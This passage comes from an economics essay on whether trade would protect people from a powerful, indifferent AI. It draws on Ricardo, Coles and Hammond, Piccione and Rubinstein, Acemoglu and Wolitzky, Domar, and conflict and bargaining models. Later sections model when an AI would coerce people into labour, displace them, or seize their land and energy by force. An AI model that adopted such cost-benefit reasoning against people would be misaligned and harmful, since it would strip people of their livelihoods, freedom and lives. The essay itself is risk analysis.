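The test shows that an AI can persist at an assigned task, but it doesn't show that an AI would want unlimited energy. His argument about incentives is stronger. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would count it as a failure and build another. An easygoing AI doesn't stop companies from building more ambitious ones, and might even build one itself to save effort.

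Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the AI not caring about anything on Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so keeping everyone alive would take 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people could therefore spare them even if the solar system were much smaller, but the solar system's size gives an indifferent AI no reason to do so. He doesn't think occasional generosity would help either. If Arnault gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible gifts.

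This reply works against random generosity, but not against a weak preference for people in particular. Because Earth's sunlight is such a small share of the total, an AI might need to care about people only very slightly to leave that sunlight alone. Yudkowsky refutes the claim that the size of the solar system makes people safe. To conclude that people would die, he would also have to show that the AI is indifferent to them, which he says requires a different and longer argument.

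### Ricardo on wages and machinery

Ricardo did not believe that the supply of labour was fixed. In the chapter "On Wages" of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he defines the natural price of labour as the wage that lets workers survive and raise enough children to keep their numbers steady. This wage also covers whatever comforts custom has made essential. The market wage can fall below this level, and Ricardo expected it to recover only when demand for labour grew or workers' privations had "reduced their number".

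That second route to recovery may not exist alongside AI. When there are fewer labourers and nothing can replace them, employers have to bid more for those who remain. If AI can do the same work, wages can't rise above the cost of replacing a worker with compute, however few people survive.

Ricardo added another chapter, "On Machinery", in 1821. In it, he withdrew his earlier opinion that machines benefited workers along with everyone else. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. In a normal year, the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000.

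One year, the capitalist has half of the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce necessities worth the same amount. After he takes his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left to spend on labour.

| | Before the machine | After the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, tools and machine | £7,000 | £14,500 |
| Available for wages | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Yearly output | £15,000 | £7,500 |
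| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 |

The capitalist is no worse off, and any fall in prices lets his £2,000 buy more, but the fund that supports the workers has shrunk by 58%. Ricardo concluded that the workers' belief that machinery often harmed them agreed with correct economics.

Ricardo also describes a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a better return by feeding fifty men's share of the food to horses. The farmer makes the switch, and the fifty men lose both their jobs and the food. This is close to the case of the tenant and the solar panels, because the new worker needs the same resource as the old one and uses it more productively. Ricardo notes that demand for labour can fall in this way even if the country's total output rises. Demand for horses fell a century later, when they were replaced in turn.

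Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but real ones spread gradually. He also expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more, which would eventually pay for new jobs, and he warned that capital would go abroad if a country rejected machines. He thought capital kept at home would always create some demand for labour, because machines need people to run them. If AI could do every kind of work, that demand would no longer be guaranteed.

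### A market that works perfectly while people starve

Coles and Hammond (1993), in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival*, prove that people can starve even when the market is working properly and there is enough food for everyone. A Walrasian, or competitive, equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply meets demand in every market and nobody is powerful enough to influence the prices. The standard theory assumes that everyone could survive without trading. Since nobody has to accept a trade that makes them worse off, everyone also survives with trade. Coles and Hammond drop this assumption, because few people could live for long on what they produce alone.

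In the main example, farmers grow a single crop using land and labour in fixed proportions. Anyone whose income can't buy enough food dies, and their labour is lost too. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people live on 150 acres. Each acre yields one ration of food, and each person needs one ration to survive and can farm two acres. Sixty people own 2.5 acres each, and the other 40 own no land.

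The 150 acres can feed more than the 100 people who live there, but 100 people could farm 200 acres, so there is too much labour. If everyone stayed alive, the landless would undercut one another until a day's wage no longer bought a day's food. The supply of labour matches demand only after 25 of the landless have died. The remaining 75 people farm all 150 acres. The 15 surviving labourers earn one ration each, and each landowner gets 2.25.

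This outcome is Pareto efficient, which means that no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. No land is idle and no food is wasted, so the only way to feed the other 25 is to give them food that someone else would have eaten. Coles and Hammond prove the efficiency result for economies with many goods and people whose needs differ. They conclude that starvation of this kind is not a market failure, and that efficiency alone is an inadequate ethical standard. Their model is static, whereas real famines unfold over months and often kill through disease, but they doubt a dynamic version would change the main lesson.

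The model does not include AI, but if machines could farm the land for almost nothing, wages would drop to almost nothing and the rent on an acre would rise to nearly the whole ration it yields. All 40 landless people would then die and the owners would have 2.5 rations each, an outcome that would also be efficient.

### Taxes, transfers and limits on data centres

Coles and Hammond also find that sharing the land equally would save everyone, as would taxing rents and paying everybody an equal share of the proceeds. With the numbers above, a two-thirds tax on rents would pay for one ration per person. A food subsidy would achieve nothing.

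| Policy | Survivors | Rations per landowner | Rations per surviving landless person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Food subsidy paid for by taxes on rents or wages | 75 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Rent tax with equal payments | 100 | 1.83 | 1 |
| Equal division of the land | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The subsidy fails because producers' prices rise by the full amount of the subsidy, and the taxes that fund it then cancel the producers' gain. The price to buyers stays the same, and so does everyone's ability to pay it. Coles and Hammond stress that this result depends on the fixed proportions of land and labour. The rent tax works because it gives people income that doesn't depend on finding work. Wages in that equilibrium are zero, so a tax on wages would raise nothing, while the rent tax would keep the landless alive even if machines did all the farming.

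Ricardo would have objected that supporting the poor encourages them to have more children, until relief absorbs the country's whole net revenue. He attacks the poor laws, England's system of public relief, on these grounds in his chapter on wages. Coles and Hammond reply that moderate prosperity seems to reduce fertility. They don't think private charity can replace taxation, because each donor has a reason to leave the giving to others.

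Smith accepts that people could lose out in this way because they also need energy and land. He concedes that if energy were all it took to make more compute, it could make economic sense to let people starve and use the energy for AI. He gives two milder precedents in which markets sent local resources to richer people far away. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and historians think that growing cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

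In the introduction he added in 2026, Smith writes that the real economic danger is AI using up the land and energy, more than AI taking everyone's job. He favours restricting data centres so that they don't use too much of either, though not necessarily through the hard cap he attributes to Senator Bernie Sanders.

Such a law would keep the rent at 12 for the tenant in the earlier example. He would need no payments from anyone, and the law might also raise his wage by keeping compute scarce. But the land would stay in a use worth 12 a day when AI companies would have paid 30. A tax and transfer avoids that loss by letting the rent rise and giving the tenant enough of the landlord's gain to pay it. In this example the gain is always large enough. If the rent rose to 300, the landlord would be 288 a day better off and the tenant would need 280. But the payment would then cover 93% of the tenant's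 rent, so he could not survive for long if it stopped.

Ricardo's warning about capital going abroad applies to both policies, since companies can build data centres in countries with looser rules or lower taxes. Land can't move abroad, so rent is safer to tax than chips.

Smith expects governments to do something of this kind if human lives are at stake. He considers it possible but unlikely that a few AI owners will use armies of robots to overthrow governments while most people starve. He also worries that AIs might one day successfully demand to own themselves, and their profits would then no longer go to people. To support the tenant, a government would have to collect the tax from the AIs.

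## When one party cannot refuse: imposed terms and forced labour

Ricardo's theorem measures each party's gains from trade against what it would have without trade, and assumes the other party can't make that alternative worse. If Portugal could make the English worse off without trade, they might accept a deal that ruined them.

### How a threat changes the terms

Suppose England has the stronger navy and threatens to smash Portugal's looms. With their looms, the Portuguese need 90 hours to make a unit of cloth and 80 to make a unit of wine, so they won't pay more than 1.125 units of wine for a unit of cloth. Without looms, they might need 180 hours to make the cloth, and would then pay up to 2.25 units of wine for it. If the English demand two units, the Portuguese have to spend 160 hours making the wine.

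This deal saves the Portuguese 20 hours compared with weaving by hand after a raid, but it takes them 70 hours more than if they had been left alone. The English give cloth that took them 100 hours to make and get wine that would have taken them 240, so they save 140 hours, up from 20 when they traded one for one. If the Portuguese believe the threat, the English don't have to smash any looms.

Coercion means making a party work or accept terms by threatening to leave it worse off than if it had been left alone. An English merchant who holds out for 1.1 units of wine is engaged in hard bargaining, not coercion, because he threatens only to keep his own cloth, and the Portuguese can still weave theirs in 90 hours. The AI companies that outbid the tenant for his land made him worse off, but this wasn't coercion either, because they weren't trying to make him agree to anything.

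Both sides of a coerced deal prefer it to no deal, so their agreement doesn't show that both have gained from dealing with each other. An AI that controlled the food supply could offer a day's food for a day's work, and hungry people would accept. Accepting would leave them better off than refusing, but only because the AI would withhold food from anyone who refused.

### Portugal under a conqueror

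Suppose a dictator of England conquers Portugal, leaving aside the cost of the war. He can assign every worker in both countries to any job, but he should still follow comparative advantage. Portugal's 170 hours make 2.125 units of wine, and England's 220 hours make 2.2 units of cloth. If he swapped the jobs, he would get only 1.89 units of cloth and 1.83 of wine.

If the Portuguese need the equivalent of 0.6 units of wine for their upkeep, the dictator can leave them that much, take the other 1.525 and send no cloth in return.

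| | England has | Portugal has |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 1 cloth, 1 wine | 1 cloth, 1 wine |
| Trade at one for one | 1.2 cloth, 1 wine | 1 cloth, 1.125 wine |
| Conquest | 2.2 cloth, 1.525 wine | 0.6 wine |

Total output is the same under trade and conquest, because the two countries specialise in the same way. Conquest changes only who gets the output. Compared with trade, the Portuguese lose a unit of cloth and 0.525 units of wine, and the English gain the same amounts. The Portuguese are also far worse off than if they had never met the English.

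The dictator leaves the workers 0.6 because he needs them alive to make wine. He might leave more if he cared about them, or tax them lightly to encourage production if he planned to stay for years, but either way the choice would be his. If he kills anyone who refuses to work, even 0.6 is a gain for the workers, because their alternative is death.

### An economy run on strength

Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007) models an economy in which people take instead of trade. It has a fixed stock of goods and a group of people ranked by strength, and everyone knows the ranking. Anyone can take anything from anyone weaker, without loss to themselves. Each person can consume only a limited amount.

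A jungle equilibrium is a distribution of goods in which nobody wants to take anything that a weaker person holds or that nobody has claimed. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that one always results when the strongest person chooses the best bundle of goods she can consume, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. They also prove that this is the only equilibrium if people's preferences and limits on consumption are mathematically smooth.

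The model also applies to houses. Suppose Ana is stronger than Ben, who is stronger than Carl. Ana and Ben like the hill house best, then the river house, while Carl prefers the river house to the hill house. Nobody wants the house by the road. In the jungle, Ana takes the hill house, Ben takes the river house, and Carl gets the house by the road.

Now suppose they can only trade, and Carl starts with the hill house, Ben with the river house and Ana with the house by the road. Carl and Ben swap, so each gets his favourite, but Ana has nothing that either of them wants. Initial ownership shapes the outcome in the market as strength does in the jungle. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, merchants use gold to buy houses from a chief, and the richest merchant gets the house that the strongest would have taken.

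Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. In the jungle, any change that doesn't hurt Ana must leave her the hill house, because it is her favourite. Any change that also doesn't hurt Ben must leave him the river house, so Carl cannot be made better off. Piccione and Rubinstein's general proof works down the ranking in the same way.

The outcome is still efficient if the weakest starve, as in Coles and Hammond's model. If there are ten rations of food and each person can eat five, Ana and Ben eat five each and Carl, the weakest, gets none. An equal split would also be efficient, so efficiency is no reason to prefer either.

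In closing remarks that he alone signs, Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise about what economics students learn. Textbooks praise markets for their efficiency, and he shows that one could praise the jungle in the same words. He thinks the choice between them depends on how we judge the wealth people bring to a market and the power they bring to a jungle. Showing that an arrangement between people and AI would be efficient therefore doesn't show that it would be good for people, since a jungle with AI at the top could also be efficient.

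The weak get something in the jungle model only because the model limits how much each agent can consume. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that the strongest would otherwise take everything, and they defend the limit by pointing out that people can physically consume only so much. That is reasonable for food and houses, but an AI might be able to use any amount of energy. Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the energy it could get, and in the jungle model that superintelligence would leave people with nothing.

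The efficiency result is also less certain to hold when somebody has to produce the goods. Piccione points out in his closing remarks that there may be several ways to make what the strongest person wants. She has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for everyone else, so weaker people can lose out even when she could help them without giving anything up.

Strength in this model can be nonviolent. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024), a book chapter based on the earlier article, includes rank, seniority, rhetoric and charm among the kinds of power that can decide who gets what. An AI that could persuade people to give up their property would rank near the top in strength, even without weapons.

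The assumption that taking uses no resources is harder to defend for labour than for goods. Rubinstein argues that when everybody knows who is stronger, the weak hand over their goods without a fight. But a worker can slack off, hide or run away, so someone who wants to live off forced labour usually has to pay for guards.

### What force costs the worker and the employer

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that for most of history the threat of force was essential to getting people to work for others. They cite an estimate by the UN's International Labour Organization that more than 12 million people were still in forced labour in the 2000s.

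In their model, an employer meets a worker who has no savings. He chooses how much to spend on "guns", which stand for anything that makes refusal costlier, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or friendly courts. He also offers a wage *w* if the work succeeds and a punishment *p* if it fails. The worker can turn him down, but then suffers the harm *g* that his guns can do before she escapes to her outside option, which is worth *ū*. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work. Her effort determines the probability of success, *a*, and costs her *c*. She accepts if

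$$a\,w - (1-a)\,p - c \ge \bar{u} - g.$$

Without guns, the employer has to offer her at least *ū*. Every unit of *g* lets him offer her one unit less.

Suppose that she could get 10 elsewhere, that she succeeds 80% of the time, and that her effort costs her 2. The table compares an employer who uses no force with one who uses five units.

| | No force | Five units of force |
|---|---|---|
| Wage if she succeeds | 15 | 10 |
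| Punishment if she fails | 0 | 5 |
| Average wage the employer pays | 12 | 8 |
| What the job is worth to her | 10 | 5 |

She has the same reason to work hard in both cases, because success leaves her 15 better off than failure. But force leaves her 5 worse off and saves the employer only 4. The difference of 1 is the punishment she suffers when she fails, which hurts her without enriching him. If his guards cost him 1, he gains 3 and together they lose 2.

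Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer, even after the employer adjusts how much effort he demands. At a given level of effort, force makes the worker worse off by *g* but saves the employer only *ag* on average, where *a* is the probability that the work succeeds, because he pays the wage only when it does. He also has to pay for the guns. Forced labour is therefore inefficient, unlike taking in the jungle, which is free.

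Output can still rise, because coerced workers work harder in the model. This fits the finding of the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman that slaves in the American South were highly productive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky deny that this made slavery efficient. If force is cheap enough, the employer pushes workers so hard that their extra output is worth less than the effort it takes.

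Force and effort also reinforce each other. Force saves the employer money only when he owes a wage, so it saves him more when his workers succeed often. More productive employers therefore demand more effort and use more force, and a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer. In an ordinary labour market, workers usually gain from having a productive employer because some of the extra output goes into their pay. The hope that a highly productive AI would pay people well therefore depends on their being able to leave.

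A better outside option raises what the employer has to offer the worker and also leads him to use less force. Because she is expensive to motivate, he settles for less effort, so he pays the success wage less often and has less to save by coercing her. In this model, land or savings that let people live without an AI employer would protect them from force as well as raise their pay.

### Free land and serfdom

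*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar, 1969) suggests that employers gain most from force when labour is scarce and land is plentiful. If a peasant can grow 10 sacks of grain on free land, a landowner has to pay him 10 to hire him. The peasant grows about 10 on the landowner's land too, so the landowner is left with nothing. But if the law forbids the peasant to leave and he can survive on 5, the landowner can take the other 5.

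Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who live without working can't all exist together, although any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers, so most farms were small enough for a family to work. Russia had free land and a class of landowners, and its peasants lost their freedom.

From the late 1400s, Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers in land because it couldn't raise enough in taxes. The land was worth little without people to work it, and after 1552 the conquest of the Volga region drew peasants away to better soil. Landowners competed for those who remained, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move, until by the mid-1600s they were serfs. Domar infers that their labour must have been very productive, because they could feed themselves and raise children while working for themselves half the time or less.

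He also challenges the idea that slavery disappears because free people work better. Suppose that a free worker produces 12 and earns 9, while a slave produces 10 and costs 4 to keep. Freeing the slave would add 2 to the country's output but 5 to the owner's costs, so the owner would refuse. Technical progress may not change this, because it can raise free wages as fast as it raises free workers' advantage in output.

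On Domar's account, slavery is more likely to end if population growth pushes wages down to subsistence. A free worker then costs hardly more than a slave and is less trouble, so owning people becomes pointless. The slaves become free, Domar writes, "provided they stay poor", and landowners can live on rent because land is now the scarce resource.

AI that could do human work cheaply would make labour abundant, as that growth in population did, pushing wages down towards the cost of upkeep and raising the value of land and energy. On Domar's reasoning, this would remove the main motive for forcing people to work, but it would also make their work nearly worthless.

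Domar's hypothesis doesn't explain every case, because it leaves out what decides whether a government will tie peasants to the land. He admits that it does little to explain England after the Black Death, when plague deaths made labour scarce yet serfdom didn't return. He guesses that the landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most workers wanted peasants to be free to move.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, which doesn't explain coercion by politics alone, scarce labour has two opposite effects. It makes output scarcer, which raises its price and makes each worker more valuable to the employer who holds her. It also raises wages in places beyond his reach, which gives her a better outside option. Employers use more force if the value of her output rises by more than her outside option, and less if it rises by less.

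In western Europe, peasants who left their lords after the Black Death could find work in the towns. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western demand for its grain kept the price up. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think these differences could explain why serfdom declined in the west but intensified in the east. This is plausible, but their article doesn't measure how much the towns or the grain price mattered.

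### A test in Bohemia

Comparing countries is a poor test of Domar's hypothesis, because countries differ in their laws and politics as well as their land. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, compare villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, where serfs needed their landlord's permission to move. Some villages had much more land per household than others, and these differences lasted for generations because neither the number of people nor the size of holdings could easily change.

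A tax register from 1757 lists how much unpaid labour each village owed its landlord. Klein and colleagues use 11,336 villages, more than 95% of the total. About 84% of them owed some forced labour. An average village had 13 households and owed 27 days of human work a week, often with draft animals as well.

A simple comparison of these villages could mislead if, for example, landlords ran different kinds of business where land was plentiful and used more forced labour for that reason. The researchers therefore matched 5,199 of the villages to records from 1654, and used only the part of the 1757 variation in land per household that the 1654 figures could predict. This deals with influences that arose after 1654, though older ones could still bias the results.

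They found that villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. Where land was scarcest, 10% more land per household meant almost 4% more days of human work. The effect weakened as land became more plentiful and disappeared at about 17 hectares of arable land per household, but more than 95% of villages had less than that. The effect was larger for human and animal work combined, with 10% more land raising the total by more than 5% in nearly 95% of the villages.

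Klein and colleagues suspect that animals made the difference because landlords could easily see whether a team of oxen had turned up. Where serfs had plenty of land, they gained more from working their own fields, so they had more reason to shirk and needed more supervision. Landlords used forced labour mostly for unskilled jobs that were easy to check, and paid wages for work that took care or skill.

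Bohemian serfs had few places to escape to. Only 3% to 4% of the population lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, and Prague was the only large one. The University of Kent's *Was Domar Right?*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports evidence that weak towns helped keep serfdom strong in eastern Europe.

The study supports Domar's claim that landlords coerce people more when labour is scarce, if the law already lets them. It can't explain why only some countries had such laws, which the researchers acknowledge may depend more on politics than on labour scarcity.

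### When an AI would force people to work

An AI that could overpower people and didn't care about them would make the same kind of calculation as Domar's slave owner. Let *V* be the value of what a person produces, *U* her upkeep and *G* the cost of guarding her. Forcing her to work pays only if

$$V > U + G \quad \text{and} \quad V > M,$$

where *M* is the most that the AI could produce by using the same inputs in some other way.

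Suppose a worker produces 10 units, her upkeep takes 4 and guarding her takes 3. Forcing her to work then leaves the AI with 3. But if machines can turn the same 7 units of land, energy and materials into 20, the AI would produce 10 more by using them for the machines instead.

At that rate, machines can produce 10 from 3.5 units of inputs, which is less than she needs to stay alive. The AI would lose by feeding her even if she needed no guarding and asked only for her upkeep. At some lower levels of machine efficiency, the AI would gain by employing her but not by forcing her to work. The table shows how much the AI would save by using her instead of machines to produce the 10.

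| Inputs machines need to produce 10 | Saved by forcing her to work | Saved by hiring her for her upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | −1 | 2 |
| 3.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |

Hiring her for the cost of her upkeep is always cheaper than forcing her, because the AI doesn't have to pay for guards. Forcing her costs 7, so the AI has a reason to do it only if she would refuse to work for less than that, for instance because she had her own land, and machines would also cost more than 7. Once machines can do the job for 6, they are cheaper than force, but the AI could still offer her 5, which would cover her upkeep and save the AI 1. When machines cost only 3.5, the AI would save nothing by hiring her at any wage she could live on.

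Cameras and software that watch everyone all the time might cut the cost of guarding from 3 to 0.5. Forced labour would then be profitable until machines could do the job for 4.5, and the range of machine costs at which people could escape force and still earn a living would almost vanish. The danger of forced labour would be greatest if cheap surveillance came before cheap robots, because cheap robots make coercion less attractive.

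An AI might, for example, gain control before it had enough robots to run power stations and chip factories. The people who knew how to run them would be very hard to replace. In a free market, their scarce skills would earn them a premium, as workers' skills do in Restrepo's model until someone automates their last task. But an AI that could coerce people would have the most to gain from forcing these workers to work, because their skills are scarce.

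Humans forced to work for an AI would still have some leverage, because skilled work is hard to supervise and easy to spoil. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers have reason to avoid getting better at their jobs, and even to sabotage their employer's equipment, because greater productivity brings more coercion. An AI that needed careful technicians might do better to pay them than to force them, but it would also have a strong reason to build robots to replace them.

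An AI that valued something only people can provide, such as songs written by humans, could have a lasting reason to keep some of them at work, whether by paying or by forcing them. For everyone else, once machines can do a person's job with fewer inputs than her upkeep requires, the main risk shifts from forced labour to displacement, which is what happened to horses. The AI then gains nothing by holding her captive, but it can gain by giving machines the land and energy that keep her alive. If she owns that land and energy, the AI has to buy them from her or take them.

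## When taking resources pays better than trading for them

An AI that wanted people's land and energy could buy them or take them. Ricardo's theorem compares trading only with living apart, so it can't show which the AI would choose. The choice depends on what the AI would gain from each option, and on how much it would lose and risk by taking.

### The basic comparison

Suppose an AI gains *g* in every period from trading with people. It could instead try to take their resources, which would end the trade whether or not it succeeded. The AI gives up *C* once to make the attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, the AI gains *v* from the resources in every period from then on. If it fails, the AI gets nothing.

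The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a gain one period later counts against the same gain now. A gain of *g* in every period is worth *g* + *dg* + *d*²*g* and so on, which adds up to *g*/(1 − *d*). Trade is therefore worth *g*/(1 − *d*) to the AI, and taking is worth *pv*/(1 − *d*) − *C*. Taking is better if

$$\frac{pv - g}{1 - d} > C.$$

Let *g* be 2, *v* be 5, *p* be 0.9 and *C* be 30. Taking then brings in an average of 4.5 per period, 2.5 more than trade.

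| Discount factor | Value of trade | Value of taking | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | −7.5 | Trade |
| 0.9 | 20 | 15 | Trade |
| 0.95 | 40 | 60 | Taking |
| 0.99 | 200 | 420 | Taking |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the extra 2.5 per period adds up to 25, which doesn't cover the cost of 30, but at 0.95 it adds up to 50, which is enough. The AI's strength and the value of the trade are the same in every row, so the results differ only because of the AI's patience.

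Patience favors trade when the prize is a one-off haul, because a patient partner has more to lose from ending a profitable relationship. Suppose the AI could seize a warehouse of goods worth 30, at a cost of 5 and with the same 90% chance of success. The raid is worth 22 however patient the AI is, while trade is worth 20 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 40 at 0.95, so only the less patient AI would raid. But land and sunlight keep yielding something every year, so a patient AI puts a high value on owning them.

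If *pv* is less than *g*, no amount of patience makes taking worthwhile. With the numbers above, this would be true only if the chance of success were below 40%. Patience can also protect people when the stronger party lives off what they continue to produce, as Thompson (2025) argues.

In the earlier example of hamburgers and cat videos, trade saved the AI 10 joules, while taking the person's energy would have given it 10,000. If the same choice came up every period, taking would bring in more on average even if only one attempt in 500 succeeded. With a 90% chance of success and a discount factor of 0.9, the AI could use up to 89,900 joules on the attempt, about nine periods' worth of the energy at stake, before trading became the better choice.

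The gap between what the AI gains by taking and by trading widens as the AI improves. If it became ten times as efficient at making both goods, both sides could still gain from trade, but trade would save the AI only 1 joule. If it took the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make ten times as many videos with them as it could before.

In the jungle model, there is a limit to how much anyone can consume, but an AI can run more copies of itself whenever it gets more energy and chips. Its *v* therefore doesn't level off the way it would for a castaway who killed his companion for food but couldn't eat twice as much.

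### What decides who would win

Economists model the chance of winning with a contest function, which converts each side's effort into odds. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey this literature. In the most common version, if the two sides put efforts *G*₁ and *G*₂ into fighting, side 1 wins with probability

$$p = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m}.$$

The exponent *m* measures how decisive the conflict is, meaning how much the outcome depends on effort rather than luck. A side that puts in four times its opponent's effort wins 80% of the time if *m* is 1 (4/(4 + 1)) and 98.5% of the time if *m* is 3 (4³/(4³ + 1), or 64/65).

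In the example with a discount factor of 0.95, taking is the better choice for the AI if its chance of winning is above 70%. To reach that chance, it would need about 2.3 times as much effort as people at an exponent of 1, but only a third more at an exponent of 3. A small lead in effort can therefore make taking better than trading when conflict is decisive.

Other versions give the defender an advantage. If defensive effort is weighted four times as heavily as attacking effort, an attacker with four times the defender's effort has a 50% chance of winning at an exponent of 1 and a 94% chance at an exponent of 3. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of these functions from real conflicts, so nobody could say which exponent was realistic for wars between people, let alone for a conflict with an AI.

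*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) points out that poorer contenders often improve their position at the expense of richer ones because they have reason to fight harder. Suppose one side has 120 units of resources and the other has 80. Each divides its units between fighting and production, and the winner gets everything that both produce. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version of the model, with an exponent of 1, both put 50 units into fighting. That leaves the richer side 70 for production and the poorer side 30, and each has an even chance of winning the total of 100. The poorer side fights harder in proportion to its means because it has more to gain by capturing the other's output than by adding to its own.

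If the gap is large enough, the poorer side runs out of resources to fight with. Suppose one side has 1,000 units of resources and the other has 10. The poorer side puts all 10 into fighting, and the richer side puts in whatever amount leaves it best off.

| Exponent | Richer side's effort | Poorer side's chance of winning | Poorer side's average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10% | 90 |
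| 3 | 41 | 1.4% | 14 |
| 5 | 28 | 0.6% | 6 |

At exponents of 1 and 3, the poorer side wins more on average than the 10 units it could have produced in peace, but at 5 it wins less. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains at the poorer side's expense only when conflict is decisive enough. But these are averages, and even in the first row the poorer side loses everything nine times out of ten.

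Comparative advantage applies to fighting as well. Suppose two sides each have 100 units of resources, but one can turn a unit into four units of output and the other into only one. The productive side gives up four units of output for each unit it puts into fighting, while its rival gives up only one, so the rival has the comparative advantage in fighting. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources put into fighting (an exponent of 1), the rival puts in 83 units against the productive side's 42 and wins two thirds of the time.

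| | Productive side | Less productive side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if property is secure | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Average winnings if it is not | 83 | 167 | 250 |

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, Skaperdas (1992) also finds that an agent tends to have less power the more its resources are worth in production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, the richest people were warriors or those who commanded them.

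The model assumes that a unit of resources gives both sides the same fighting power, so it doesn't show that people would have the upper hand over a highly productive AI. An AI that was a thousand times better than people at production and a million times better at fighting would have the comparative advantage in fighting. People would then have the comparative advantage in production but no way of keeping what they produced.

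### How insecurity changes trade

When property isn't secure, trading partners have to put resources into protecting it, and they can lose more this way than they gain from trade. In one of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, two parties can make butter together or margarine separately. Either can seize the butter but not the margarine. Suppose each has 100 units of resources, enough to make 100 units of butter or 60 of margarine. With secure property, each would get 100 units of butter. Without it, if each party's share of the butter equals its share of the weapons (an exponent of 1), both put half their resources into weapons and end up with 50 units of butter. They would do better to make margarine separately and get 60 units each.

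The margarine is the kind of outside option Ricardo assumed, and it protects both parties only because nobody can steal it. People who stopped trading with an AI to live on their own farms would also need those farms to be safe from seizure.

Trade can also raise the stakes of a conflict. In another model from the survey, two countries dispute an input to production, such as oil. Suppose each country has 100 workers and 200 barrels are in dispute. They split the oil in proportion to the workers each puts in its army. A country's output is the square root of its barrels multiplied by its remaining workers. Both countries can exchange oil for labour on a world market.

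| | Soldiers in each country | Output of each country |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 33 | 82 |
| Trade, a barrel costs 0.4 workers | 20 | 95 |
| Trade, a barrel costs 1 worker | 50 | 75 |

Cheap oil on the world market makes the disputed barrels less worth fighting for, so both countries cut their armies and also gain from trade. When oil is expensive, both raise larger armies, which cancel each other out. With 50 soldiers each, they produce 75 with trade and would produce 71 without it. But if they had been unable to trade from the start, they would have raised smaller armies and produced 82.

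In *Trade and Insecure Resources*, Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2015) show that this result doesn't depend on particular equations. When two rival countries both export goods that use a lot of a disputed resource, free trade can leave both worse off than no trade. They may trade freely anyway, because at some prices they face a prisoner's dilemma in which free trade is better for each country whatever the other does.

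Insecurity can reverse the pattern of trade. A country with plenty of labour would normally export goods that take a lot of labour to make. If its army absorbs enough workers, it may have to import those goods instead, so its comparative advantage then depends on its conflicts as well as its productivity.

AI could increase the incentive to take resources, as expensive oil does. In the earlier example of the tenant, demand from data centres raised the rent on a plot from 12 to 30 a day. The higher rent benefits the landowner, but if his title isn't secure, it also increases the reward for taking the land from him.

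Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), however, find in *Trading with the Enemy* that when rivals trade with each other instead of with the rest of the world, each has less reason to arm against a given opponent. If both own a similar mix of resources, arming falls overall, but if their resources differ, one of them may arm more. People and AIs would probably own very different resources, so this result offers them limited reassurance.

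### The bargain that a costly war leaves open

Even a party that would win a war has a reason to avoid it. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly and risky, there is almost always some settlement that both sides would prefer to war.

Suppose an AI and humanity dispute a prize worth 100. The AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and each side would lose 5 by fighting, whoever wins. The AI can expect 90 − 5 = 85 from war, and people can expect 10 − 5 = 5. Any split that gives the AI at least 85 and people at least 5 leaves neither side worse off than war would. People therefore keep between 5 and 15 in such a split. The width of this range, 10, equals the combined losses the two sides avoid by not fighting.

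This range, like the limits on the price of English cloth, depends on what each side would get without a deal. The alternative here is war rather than self-sufficiency, so the peaceful split depends on power, not productivity. People would keep 5 to 15 whether they had produced all of the prize or none of it.

The table shows how the range changes with the odds and the costs.

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Cost of war to people | What people keep |
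|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 45 to 55 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 5 to 15 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 1 to 11 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 5 | 5 to 40 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 5 | 0 to 6 |

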